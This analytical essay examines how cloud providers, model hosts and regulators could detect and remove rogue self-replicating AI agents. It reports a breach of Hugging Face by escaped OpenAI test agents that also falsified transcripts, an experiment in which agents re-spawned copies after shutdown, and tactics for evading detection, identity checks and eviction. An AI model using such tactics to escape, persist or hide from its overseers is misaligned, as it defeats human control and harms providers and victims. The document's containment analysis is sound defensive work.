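ROME's case suggests that what a machine does to other machines is the most useful thing a provider can watch. Almost every provider bans scanning networks, trying stolen passwords and attacking websites, so it can act without knowing whether a person or an agent is responsible. The targets may also complain, giving the provider evidence it could not have collected itself.

This makes an agent that spreads by breaking into other machines much easier to spot than one that rents them. Providers will also tend to find the agents that are already attacking somebody first, which is the right order of priority. But a quiet agent isn't necessarily harmless. It may be saving money or preparing something while its traffic consists of encrypted connections to ordinary websites. Bollinger and colleagues expect an agent that runs its own model to use standard web protocols and so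 blend in with normal browsing.

A rogue agent's inference produces no equivalent of mining-pool traffic. An agent that hosts its own weights can run for hours without sending anything over the network, and when it does connect to something, the destination depends on the task.

### What privacy puts out of reach

A cloud provider could most directly learn what an agent is doing by reading its instructions and notes. Companies that serve a model themselves can monitor prompts automatically. On a rented machine, the text passes between the customer's own programs, so the provider would have to read the machine's memory or disk to see it.

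*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* expresses doubt that this kind of monitoring would be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale. For customers who run their own models on rented hardware, it suggests that privacy-preserving inspection might first need advances in confidential computing.

At present, confidential computing mostly hinders inspection, because the provider can't read the encrypted memory. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to the GPU. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that lets an outsider verify what the system is running. But attestation and isolation tools don't reveal how a customer uses the GPU, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

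Encrypted memory is less of an obstacle to finding a miner than to finding a rogue agent, because the provider can still see the miner's connection to its mining pool. The provider has no other evidence as good for identifying an agent.

Power and utilisation readings are less intrusive, but a provider can't always trust them. Monfared and colleagues warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. A customer who rents a whole physical server may have that control. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on readings nobody has tampered with.

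A probe on the power cable avoids the problem, because the customer's software can't alter what it measures. But very detailed physical measurements can compromise privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical side channels to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. The once-a-second readings are far too coarse for that, so a provider has good reason to prefer them where it can trust them.

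Monfared and colleagues propose sending the GPU timed puzzles instead, one of which is a hash search much like a miner's. If the answers come back late, the GPU is probably busy with something else. The method reveals nothing about the customer's data, but the provider learns only that the GPU is busy, which is normal for an expensive machine.

### What a flag can justify

Combining weak signals is still worthwhile. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that a warning about dangerous content together with a jump in computing use could justify inspecting particular logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. If the provider can't read what's on a rented machine, the warning would have to come from outgoing traffic or the account.

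In the fleet example, one account check produced about 11 false flags for every true one. A provider that automatically shut down every flagged machine would interrupt about 11 legitimate workloads to stop one rogue agent. Some of those workloads would be hospital systems or products with thousands of users. Automatically shutting down a confirmed miner is much easier to justify, since the customer usually wants it gone.

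Milder steps make more sense at this stage. The provider could ask the account holder to confirm their identity again, refuse to allocate new machines until they do, or limit connections to unfamiliar destinations. These steps would annoy a legitimate customer without stopping their work, and they would keep a rogue agent from expanding while the provider investigated.

Asking the customer works best when the machine has been hijacked, because the customer can look at it and say the model isn't theirs. If the agent opened the account itself, the provider's email goes to the agent, and a language model can write a convincing reply about a small business that needs a GPU. The agent would find it harder to pass a live call or a check of original documents, unless a person was helping it.

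## Agents that run on a small machine and call a model elsewhere

An agent uses more resources than a miner only if it runs the model itself, which takes GPU memory, large files and a lot of power. It can instead call a model hosted by another company and run only its harness on one of the cheapest machines a cloud provider rents. That machine shows less load than it would with a miner on it, because a miner uses every processor core it can get.

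Calling a model elsewhere makes an agent harder to detect from the machine it runs on. But the agent then depends on whoever serves the model, who can read what it sends and cut it off.

### One step of such an agent

Suppose an agent has to check a website and note any price changes. The harness collects the text the model needs, including the agent's instructions, its notes, what has happened so far and a list of available tools. It sends this text over an encrypted connection to the model host's API, an address where programs can request output from the model. It also sends a key, a long password that identifies the account to charge.

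The host runs the model on the text and returns a reply, which may be a request to fetch a certain page. The harness fetches the page, adds it to the stored text and sends everything to the model again. Only the harness contacts the website, but the model's replies determine what it does.

Running the harness takes little computing power on the small machine, since it mostly waits between requests. A harness that sends 100,000 tokens of text (about 400 kilobytes) every 30 seconds sends 48 MB an hour, or about 0.1 Mbit/s, a fraction of what a video call needs. An agent that compiles software or runs a web browser puts more load on the machine, as does a programmer doing the same work.

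The machine's provider sees a small machine, the account that pays for it, and the addresses it contacts. One of those addresses belongs to the model host, but thousands of legitimate programs contact it too, so this connection is much weaker evidence than a connection to a mining pool. The provider also sees the traffic from the agent's actions, which can reveal the agent if it attacks other machines.

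The model host can read the agent's instructions and notes, every action the model proposes, and the result that the harness reports in its next request. It also knows the API key, the network address behind each request and the amount of use. However, it sees only the harness's report of what happened, which may be false.

Some companies both rent out machines and serve models. AWS, which serves models through Bedrock, could in principle connect a suspicious machine with the model requests coming from it, but its commitments to customers may limit how far it can do that.

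### What the model host can do

A model host can monitor requests automatically, revoke a key, or refuse to serve a customer. Revoking a key stops every harness that relies on it, whichever cloud provider the harness runs on, without that provider's help.

A mining pool has a weaker version of this power. It can block an operator's wallet address, but the operator can switch the same miners to another pool and earn about as much. An agent can switch to another model host only if it has an account or a key there, and the new model may be less capable.

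Without a working key, the agent also can't plan a response, because the model did its planning. The harness can only do what somebody already programmed it to do, such as try a second key. The agent's notes may survive on the small machine, but nothing will act on them until the agent gets another model.

The model host can also use its logs to find the machines. If 40 network addresses have used one key, the host can notify the providers that those addresses belong to. A provider that finds a harness should therefore report the key to the model host before deleting the machine, and the host should save the list of addresses before revoking the key.

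A host that reads an agent's text still can't tell whether anyone authorised the agent. Automatic filters mostly look for dangerous content and can block people who have good reasons to send it. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosts' filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

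A filter that strict would stop many attackers too, but it would probably miss a rogue agent that earned money by translating documents, because the agent's requests would look like a translation firm's. The model host might still identify the agent from its notes, for example if they discussed avoiding shutdown, so the host has far better evidence than the machine's provider does. Some business customers have agreements that the host won't keep their prompts, which makes it difficult to check past requests if the host later becomes suspicious.

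### Four ways to reach a model

How easily anyone can use these powers depends on how the agent gets its access.

| Source of the model | Who pays the model host | Who can stop the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account with a commercial API | The agent or an accomplice | The model host | The account may look like any other customer's |
| Reseller | The reseller, or the owner of a key it has stolen | The reseller, or the host by cutting off the reseller | The host may not know which buyer sent a request |
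| Stolen key | The key's owner | The owner or the host | Neither may know about the theft |
| Unprotected public model server | Nobody; the server's owner bears the running costs | The owner or the owner's network provider | There is no key to revoke, and the owner may be hard to find |

A commercial API gives the defender the most control, because one company reads the requests and runs the model. A legitimate reseller can give nearly as much if it keeps records of its customers and answers the host's questions about them. A criminal reseller has good reason not to answer. The host can revoke the stolen keys the reseller uses, which cuts off all its buyers at once until the reseller gets new ones.

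When an agent uses a stolen key, the host and the victim both want to stop it, as in most cryptojacking cases. The victim is also more likely to notice than the owner of a hijacked GPU, because most hosts charge by the token and every request adds to the bill. A spending cap on each key limits the damage even if nobody is watching.

### LLMjacking since 2024

The security company Sysdig gave LLMjacking its name in a report published on 6 May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach hosted models, in this case Anthropic's Claude. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody noticed. It also found signs that the intruders were giving others access through an intermediary server, which suggested that they were selling it.

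Sysdig's $46,000 figure is a potential cost, and a single agent would probably run up far less. The agent in the earlier example sends 100,000 tokens every 30 seconds, or 288 million a day. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that costs about $860 a day, and discounts for repeated text could reduce it several times over. It would take more than 50 such agents to reach Sysdig's figure. A single agent might therefore go unnoticed on the bill for much longer than a reseller, whose charges would stand out within a day.

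By 2026 the resale had become more organised. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, observed through decoy AI services. Automated scanners searched the internet for unprotected services. Other machines then tested those services, typically two to eight hours after they appeared in public scans. A marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

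The decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, but this number is a poor measure of the size of the resale business. Cohen and Fogel explain in a longer version of the report that the sessions came from several groups. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign, which looked for servers that connect models to a company's files and databases. Pillar also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in describing them as a serious threat.

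People ran all of these operations. The cases are good evidence that someone can get access to a capable model without passing the host's own identity checks, and that owners of keys and servers don't always protect them. They are not evidence that an agent has ever sought such access on its own, or could keep running on it for long. An agent that loses its only model can no longer act, so it can't look for another key as a criminal can when a stolen one stops working.

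### Unprotected model servers

An agent could avoid keys by using a model that somebody has left open to the public. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on the user's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, often without a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint search for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. This total includes every server visible at any point in that period, and 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

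About 5,000 of the servers had what SentinelLABS calls high capability and high availability, and they were reachable 87% of the time on average. "Capability" seems to refer largely to features, such as whether the model can call tools, and doesn't measure how well the model performs a task. SentinelLABS doesn't count the servers that could run a model good enough for a demanding agent, though its other figures suggest most couldn't.

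The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, and the smaller sizes were nearly as common. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, is larger and newer than most of these models. Many of the servers may also lack the memory to run it, since it needs almost twice as much as a 14-billion-parameter model at the same precision.

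Not every exposed server is usable, either. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed servers, of which only 1,500, or about 14%, answered at least one of two harmless test prompts. Estimates of the total number of exposed servers also vary. The security company Cyera put the total at roughly 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx (2026). None of these totals is a good guide to how many servers an agent could depend on.

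This is one of the easier parts of the problem for cloud providers. The largest clouds hosted 32% of the servers that SentinelLABS found, or about 56,000. A provider can find open servers on its own network as the researchers did, by checking from outside which addresses answer, and then ask the customer to set a password. It doesn't have to read anyone's disk or decide whether an agent is involved, and most customers would be glad to hear about the mistake.

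The rest are harder to deal with. Another 32% of the servers were on home and telecom networks, where nobody may have the authority to shut them down quickly. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of between 16% and 19%, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could shut down all the servers. An agent using them would have only weak models and would lose access when owners turned their computers off at night, but no model host would be reading its requests, and it wouldn't need a key that a host could revoke.

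### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In this case, the company serving the model had complete control over it. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models in its own evaluation environment, without the safety filters it uses for customers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had authorised the test but not the attack, so the case is more like ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, than like an agent nobody was supposed to be running.

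OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. They got out through flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software packages, and then worked through other people's machines. One was a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and others were Hugging Face's servers, 41 of which ran the agents' commands. OpenAI ran the models throughout, so removing the agents from any of these machines would have ended their use of that machine without stopping the inference.

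The agents took credentials and four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Hugging Face closed the flaws on its own machines, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the model behind the attack. Hugging Face's logs held more than 17,000 events from the attack, yet when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

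| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the evaluation; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reports unusual activity at OpenAI |
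| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents with the breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and inference on the main research model |

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs and six days to end all inference on the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The agents had moved faster, taking less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

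Most of the delay came before that alert. On 27 June, 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the runs, its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point but didn't recognise how serious their behaviour was.

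*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so the shutdown on 19 July didn't end it either. METR doesn't know why the runs ended then. The alert a week later concerned other activity, directed at OpenAI's own systems.

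OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what its models write while reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested its safeguards on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the same settings would cause across millions of ordinary requests.

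A model host dealing with a customer's agent would have its filters on, an advantage OpenAI gave up for the test. In most other ways, the host would be in a worse position than OpenAI was. OpenAI owned the harness and the logs as well as the model, and it could stop an evaluation without cutting off a paying business. The host would see only the agent's requests, mixed in with those of many other customers.

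It would also have to rely more on what the harness reported. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, so the transcripts did not always show the command that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A host that serves somebody else's harness has no such logs of its own to compare with the harness's reports.

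The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when they found that both involved the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. A cloud provider that finds a harness on a small machine may be able to identify the model host much sooner, from the API address and key in the agent's files. It can then ask the host to stop the agent's inference the same day, provided it knows whom to contact and the host has someone on duty who can authorize it.

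## Removal and return: payment, speed and the supply of new machines

Shutting down a miner or an agent has a lasting effect only if replacements arrive more slowly than providers remove them. Miners mostly steal their cloud machines, because mining rarely earns enough to cover the rent. An agent that sold useful work might cover its rent, so it could return by renting new machines, which miners can rarely afford to do.

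### What a miner earns and what an agent would have to earn

Monero pays 0.6 coins for each block, plus small fees, and miners find a block about every two minutes. All the miners together therefore receive about 432 coins a day, and each one's average share depends on its speed:

$$\text{daily income} = \frac{\text{miner's speed}}{\text{network's speed}} \times 432 \times \text{price of one coin}$$

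The fast desktop processor in the RandomX benchmarks computes 5,770 hashes per second. The coin's price and the network's speed change daily, but at an assumed $350 and 5 billion hashes per second, the processor earns about 17 cents a day. Renting a cloud machine of similar power at $0.30 an hour would cost $7.20 a day, about 41 times as much. Even at 5 cents an hour, the rent would be about seven times the income.

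A higher coin price could make mining on rented machines profitable only briefly, because people would rent more of them, the network's speed would rise and each miner's share would fall. Owners of efficient processors with cheap electricity can keep mining when the income is far below a cloud provider's rent, and so can cryptojackers, who pay no rent. On the same assumptions, a thousand stolen machines earn the operator about $175 a day and cost the victims $7,200 a day.

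An agent running Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 pays $24 to $48 a day in rent, based on the May 2026 price range of $1 to $2 an hour in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. If it earns $60 a day from small translation or programming jobs, it has $12 to $36 left, or $24 at $1.50 an hour.

The $60 a day is purely an assumption. Working around the clock, the agent would need to earn only $2.50 an hour, but it would have to find customers, satisfy them and receive their payments without a person's help.

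A rogue agent would also face the same kind of competition as a miner does. Any business can rent the same GPU and run the same public model without having to hide. If small translation jobs pay well, more businesses will automate them, and the price will fall towards the cost of computing. Selling the model's raw output would already lose money. A single stream on an A100 produces at most about 3.2 million tokens a day, worth about $10 at $3 per million. Serving many streams at once would bring in more, but the big model hosts do that too.

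A self-supporting agent is possible but not likely. It would still differ from a miner, whose income depends only on its share of the hashing, because an agent that does something unusually well can charge more for it.

### Whether paying for computing power is easy to block

People who worry about rogue agents disagree about which step would stop them. One view is that an agent may well get away with earning or stealing money online but would struggle to spend it on GPUs, because sellers can check their customers. The risk of being noticed would rise as the agent grew, since every new machine adds a payment and an account.

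The opposing view is that blocking the purchase would mean controlling everyone who sells or rents out a server with eight GPUs or a smaller machine. These machines are spread across many countries with different rules, and an agent could pay people to deal with the sellers. Those who hold this view often concede that governments and companies could keep rogue agents off most of the world's GPUs, but they doubt that anyone could remove the last few agents.

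The two sides mostly disagree about whether rogue agents can be eliminated. A provider that only wants to contain them, as with miners, can accept both that checks on buyers would keep their number small and that a few would get through.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a technology-risk nonprofit, is more pessimistic. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes him on an agent that has left its developer's servers for other hardware. He says that either the agent pays for the service or the people who pay don't know it is there, so "they can't unplug you."

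This is true of the developer, which has no control over somebody else's GPUs. The company that owns the hardware can unplug any machine, but it may not have a reason to. Aguirre's two cases differ on this point. A customer who is unknowingly paying for an agent will want it gone as soon as someone points it out, but if the agent pays its own bill, nobody asks the provider to do anything.

If a rogue agent pays on time, the provider's interests favour leaving it alone. Investigating the account takes staff time, and if the suspicion is correct, the provider loses a paying customer. It has little reason to act until the agent harms somebody who complains or the law makes the provider responsible.

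If a rogue agent pays with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank will probably reverse the charge within weeks, and the provider can close the account for ordinary payment fraud. Only an agent that pays with legitimate money will avoid the fraud department's attention.

### What the law requires providers to ask

A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 is the closest the US government has come to a general identity check for cloud customers. According to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, cloud providers would have had to find out which customers were foreign, which in practice meant asking Americans for documents too. For each foreign customer, they would have kept the name, address, telephone number, payment card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the network address and time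 of every login.

Records like these would be most useful after a provider had found one agent. If accounts at three companies used the same wallet or telephone number, investigators could connect the accounts and close them all. CDT supported the rule's aim but objected that it would force providers to disclose information that US law protects. It also warned that the record-keeping might conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

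The newer American rules are meant instead to keep advanced chips from China and certain other countries. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some exports to China on several conditions, including that the buyer runs "rigorous Know Your Customer" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

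Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, where TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 5,000 TPP, so it would take about 2,400 of them to reach the threshold. An agent running on one A100 is far below that, and it has no headquarters for the rule to apply to.

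The rule could still help a little. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centres that want American chips therefore have a strong reason to learn who their large customers are, and some may find it simpler to ask every customer the same questions.

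It also sets a precedent. BIS had previously advised that export controls didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. It adds that BIS had earlier supported a new law on the subject, apparently believing that it needed one. A court might also decide that BIS needs a new law, so the precedent is weak legal support for an identity rule that would cover small renters too.

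The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to verify who is renting a machine, and the GDPR discourages them from collecting more personal data than they need.

That leaves the decision largely to each company, and practice varies. Smaller GPU marketplaces, some of which rent out other people's hardware, may require only a working payment method. One renter reported getting three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. The anecdote is old, and the seller may have tightened its rules since, but the order was sizable. At Palisade's prices, those 24 GPUs would cost $60 to $96 an hour.

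### When the number of copies grows

In the argument from precedent, the number of copies grows when $b$, the new copies per running copy per day, is larger than $r$, the fraction that providers remove per day. A copy lasts $D = 1/r$ days on average, so the same condition is:

$$b \times D > 1$$

Multiplying the number of new copies that one copy starts each day by the number of days before a provider removes it gives the average number of copies it starts in total. At 0.2 new copies a day and removal after 10 days, that number is 2, so ten copies lead to 20, which lead to 40. If removal takes 3 days, it is 0.6. Ten copies then lead to six, those lead to three or four, and the line ends after about 25 copies, including the first ten.

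If each new copy cost $120 for a new account and some rent in advance, an agent with $24 a day left after rent could pay for one every five days, or 0.2 a day. If a provider removed every copy after exactly three days, no copy could pay for a successor by itself, though several could pool their money. The agent would still have any savings it kept in a wallet or an account elsewhere.

Identity checks are therefore useful even if a determined agent can get past them. Suppose a stricter check raises the cost of a new copy from $120 to $300, because the agent has to pay somebody to vouch for it. Then $b$ falls to 0.08, and removal after 10 days is fast enough to shrink the population.

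Agents that break into machines could spread much faster. In a harder version of Palisade's test, each copy also had to launch the next attack by itself, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs. If a copy made one attempt an hour, it would average 1.5 new copies a day.

| How the agent gets machines | New copies per day | Removal after 3 days | Removal after 10 days | Removal after 20 days |
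|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents, $300 per new copy | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rents, $120 per new copy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaks in, one attempt an hour | 1.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 30 |

Providers would have to remove copies within 16 hours on average to shrink the population in the last row. But that row assumes an undefended GPU server is always within reach, as it was in Palisade's test. Copying takes less than an hour, and an agent would probably spend far longer than that looking for suitable machines.

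### How long copies would last

There are good reasons not to rely here on the figure of 10 days for detecting an intrusion from Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* report. Using it would put a renting agent at 2 in the table.

First, it is a median, and the growth condition depends on the mean. Suppose providers remove nine copies out of ten after 3 days, but the tenth lasts 60 days. The mean is then 8.7 days, and if each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, the population grows, even though the median of 3 days would suggest that it shrinks. The few long-lived copies make most of the new ones. A provider that already catches most agents within days would therefore gain more from finding the old ones than from catching the rest an hour sooner.

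Mandiant also counts only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, and an intrusion has a victim with a reason to look. An agent that rents its own GPU has no such victim, so it could last much longer than 10 days. But an owner might discover an agent sooner on a hijacked GPU server than on an office computer, because the server is expensive and the owner may notice the slower service.

Removal times also differ between providers, and the slowest provider matters most. If one company removes agents after 3 days and another after 20, an agent that makes 0.2 new copies a day dies out at the first company and quadruples with each generation at the second. The faster company keeps its own machines mostly free of agents, but new copies continue to arrive from the slower one. In Gulf News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, describes the same problem between countries,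 where somebody shuts a model down in one place while it is "popping up over in Russia".

Thickstun considers this unrealistic for now, because the most capable models need huge data centres and few places can host them. He adds in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are scarce, and that agents would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas says a shortage of computing power also limits criminals who use AI.

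Both are right about the largest models. Thickstun also says he would take the fear more seriously if there were theoretical evidence that such a model could replicate on other systems. Palisade had already published a working demonstration in May 2026, using models that fit on one or two GPUs. GPU scarcity would still slow those agents down, because a growing population would have to outbid businesses for more GPUs. Scarcity would hinder agents much less on CPU machines, which can run some mid-sized models.

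The supply of machines limits miners in a different way. Since mining earns less than the machines cost to rent, a miner can't fund its own spread, and better protection of credentials reduces $b$ directly. The same protection would stop agents that break in, but not an agent that rents machines with money it earned honestly.

### Agents that something kept shutting down

Growth also depends on whether an agent reacts sensibly when a provider removes it. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested this on 21 model variants. Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of programs automatically. Kubernetes groups a program's copies into a "deployment", which sets how many should run.

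The agent had instructions to keep its service continuously available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of its copies fell. The instructions included a warning that the cluster might reduce existing services to save resources. An automatic process then kept reducing the number of copies.

The process would also remove any copies added to the same deployment, so the agent had to create a separate one, which the process left alone. The researchers recorded whether the agent checked its status, decided to respond, started at least one new copy anywhere, and moved to a separate deployment. They also counted how often an agent created more than three copies.

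| Model | Started a new copy | Moved to a separate deployment | Made more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 21 variants, 18 started a new copy in at least some runs, but only seven ever made the move. Qwen2.5-72B set its deployment to nine copies and, when the number fell, set it to nine again. Other agents overreacted. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already created a working replacement, but when it saw the original still shrinking, it created another deployment it didn't need.

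Excess copies cost a provider money, but they also help it find the agents making them. An account that jumps from one copy to nine just after a shutdown is easy to notice, so the least careful agents in this test would have been the easiest to find.

The results are weak evidence about whether an agent would try to survive without being asked, because the agent was instructed to maintain availability and creating a deployment is a normal way to do that. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

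Returning was also far easier than it would be after a real eviction. The agent still had access to the cluster, and its program was already stored there, so it could start a new copy with one command. It needed no new account, money or GPU. The process that reduced the number of copies also never checked for new ones.

In effect, the researchers did only half of an eviction, because they stopped the workload but left its access open. A provider could make the same mistake by deleting an agent's machines while its login still worked. The test suggests that some models released by mid-2025 would have used that access to return, but that most would have failed to. If the provider cancelled the login first, even the most capable models would have had to start again somewhere else.

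### Evicting the wrong customer

Fast removal keeps $D$ low but leaves less time to check whether the suspicion is correct. A business that loses its machines without warning may lose sales, data and its own customers' trust. The provider loses future rent and may also lose a lawsuit. If a company that spends $200,000 a month leaves after one such mistake, the provider loses $2.4 million a year in revenue, which is more than a single-GPU agent would pay in a century.

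The trade-off depends on how reliable the flags are. Let $p$ be the share of flags that are correct, $C$ the cost of evicting a legitimate customer, and $H$ the harm that evicting a rogue agent prevents. Evicting every flagged customer does more good than damage only if:

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the earlier fleet example, one account check was right 8% of the time, so $H$ would have to be about 11 times $C$. Adding a second, independent check raised that to 89%, so $H$ could be as low as an eighth of $C$.

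$H$ includes the harm from all the copies the agent would go on to start. If each copy leads to 0.6 more, evicting one prevents about 2.5 copies, including the agent itself. If each leads to 2, the number keeps growing until the agents run short of machines or money. Hasty evictions are therefore easiest to defend when the population is growing, but a provider that sees only its own machines can hardly know whether it is.

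Giving a day's warning before shutdown does little harm when the agent rents its machines. If each agent makes 0.2 new copies a day, waiting 24 hours for the customer to reply allows one extra copy for every five agents. The delay matters more with an agent that breaks into a new machine every 16 hours, but its attacks are visible from outside, which gives the provider much better evidence. The provider can therefore stop an attacking machine at once and give the customer time to respond when an account is quiet. A warning does let the agent save its work elsewhere, though a well-built agent will have done that already.

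For both cryptominers and rogue agents, suspending a machine is better than deleting it. The provider can freeze the machine, keep its disk and cancel its access to other services. If the customer turns out to be legitimate, they lose only some hours of service, and if not, the provider still has the evidence. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give customers a reason when they suspend an account for breaking the terms of service, and saying only that a classifier flagged the account would be a poor reason.

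Providers could use their contracts to give themselves a better reason for removing accounts, as AWS did for mining. A contract could require every account to name a person who is responsible for what runs on it and can be reached within a day. An account without one would breach the contract whatever it was running, so the provider wouldn't have to prove that it had found a rogue agent. Most legitimate customers could comply with one phone call, although a small firm whose only administrator was on holiday might still lose its service.

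An agent could pay someone to take the call, but that would make each new copy more expensive, and a provider would very likely notice the same person vouching for dozens of unrelated accounts.
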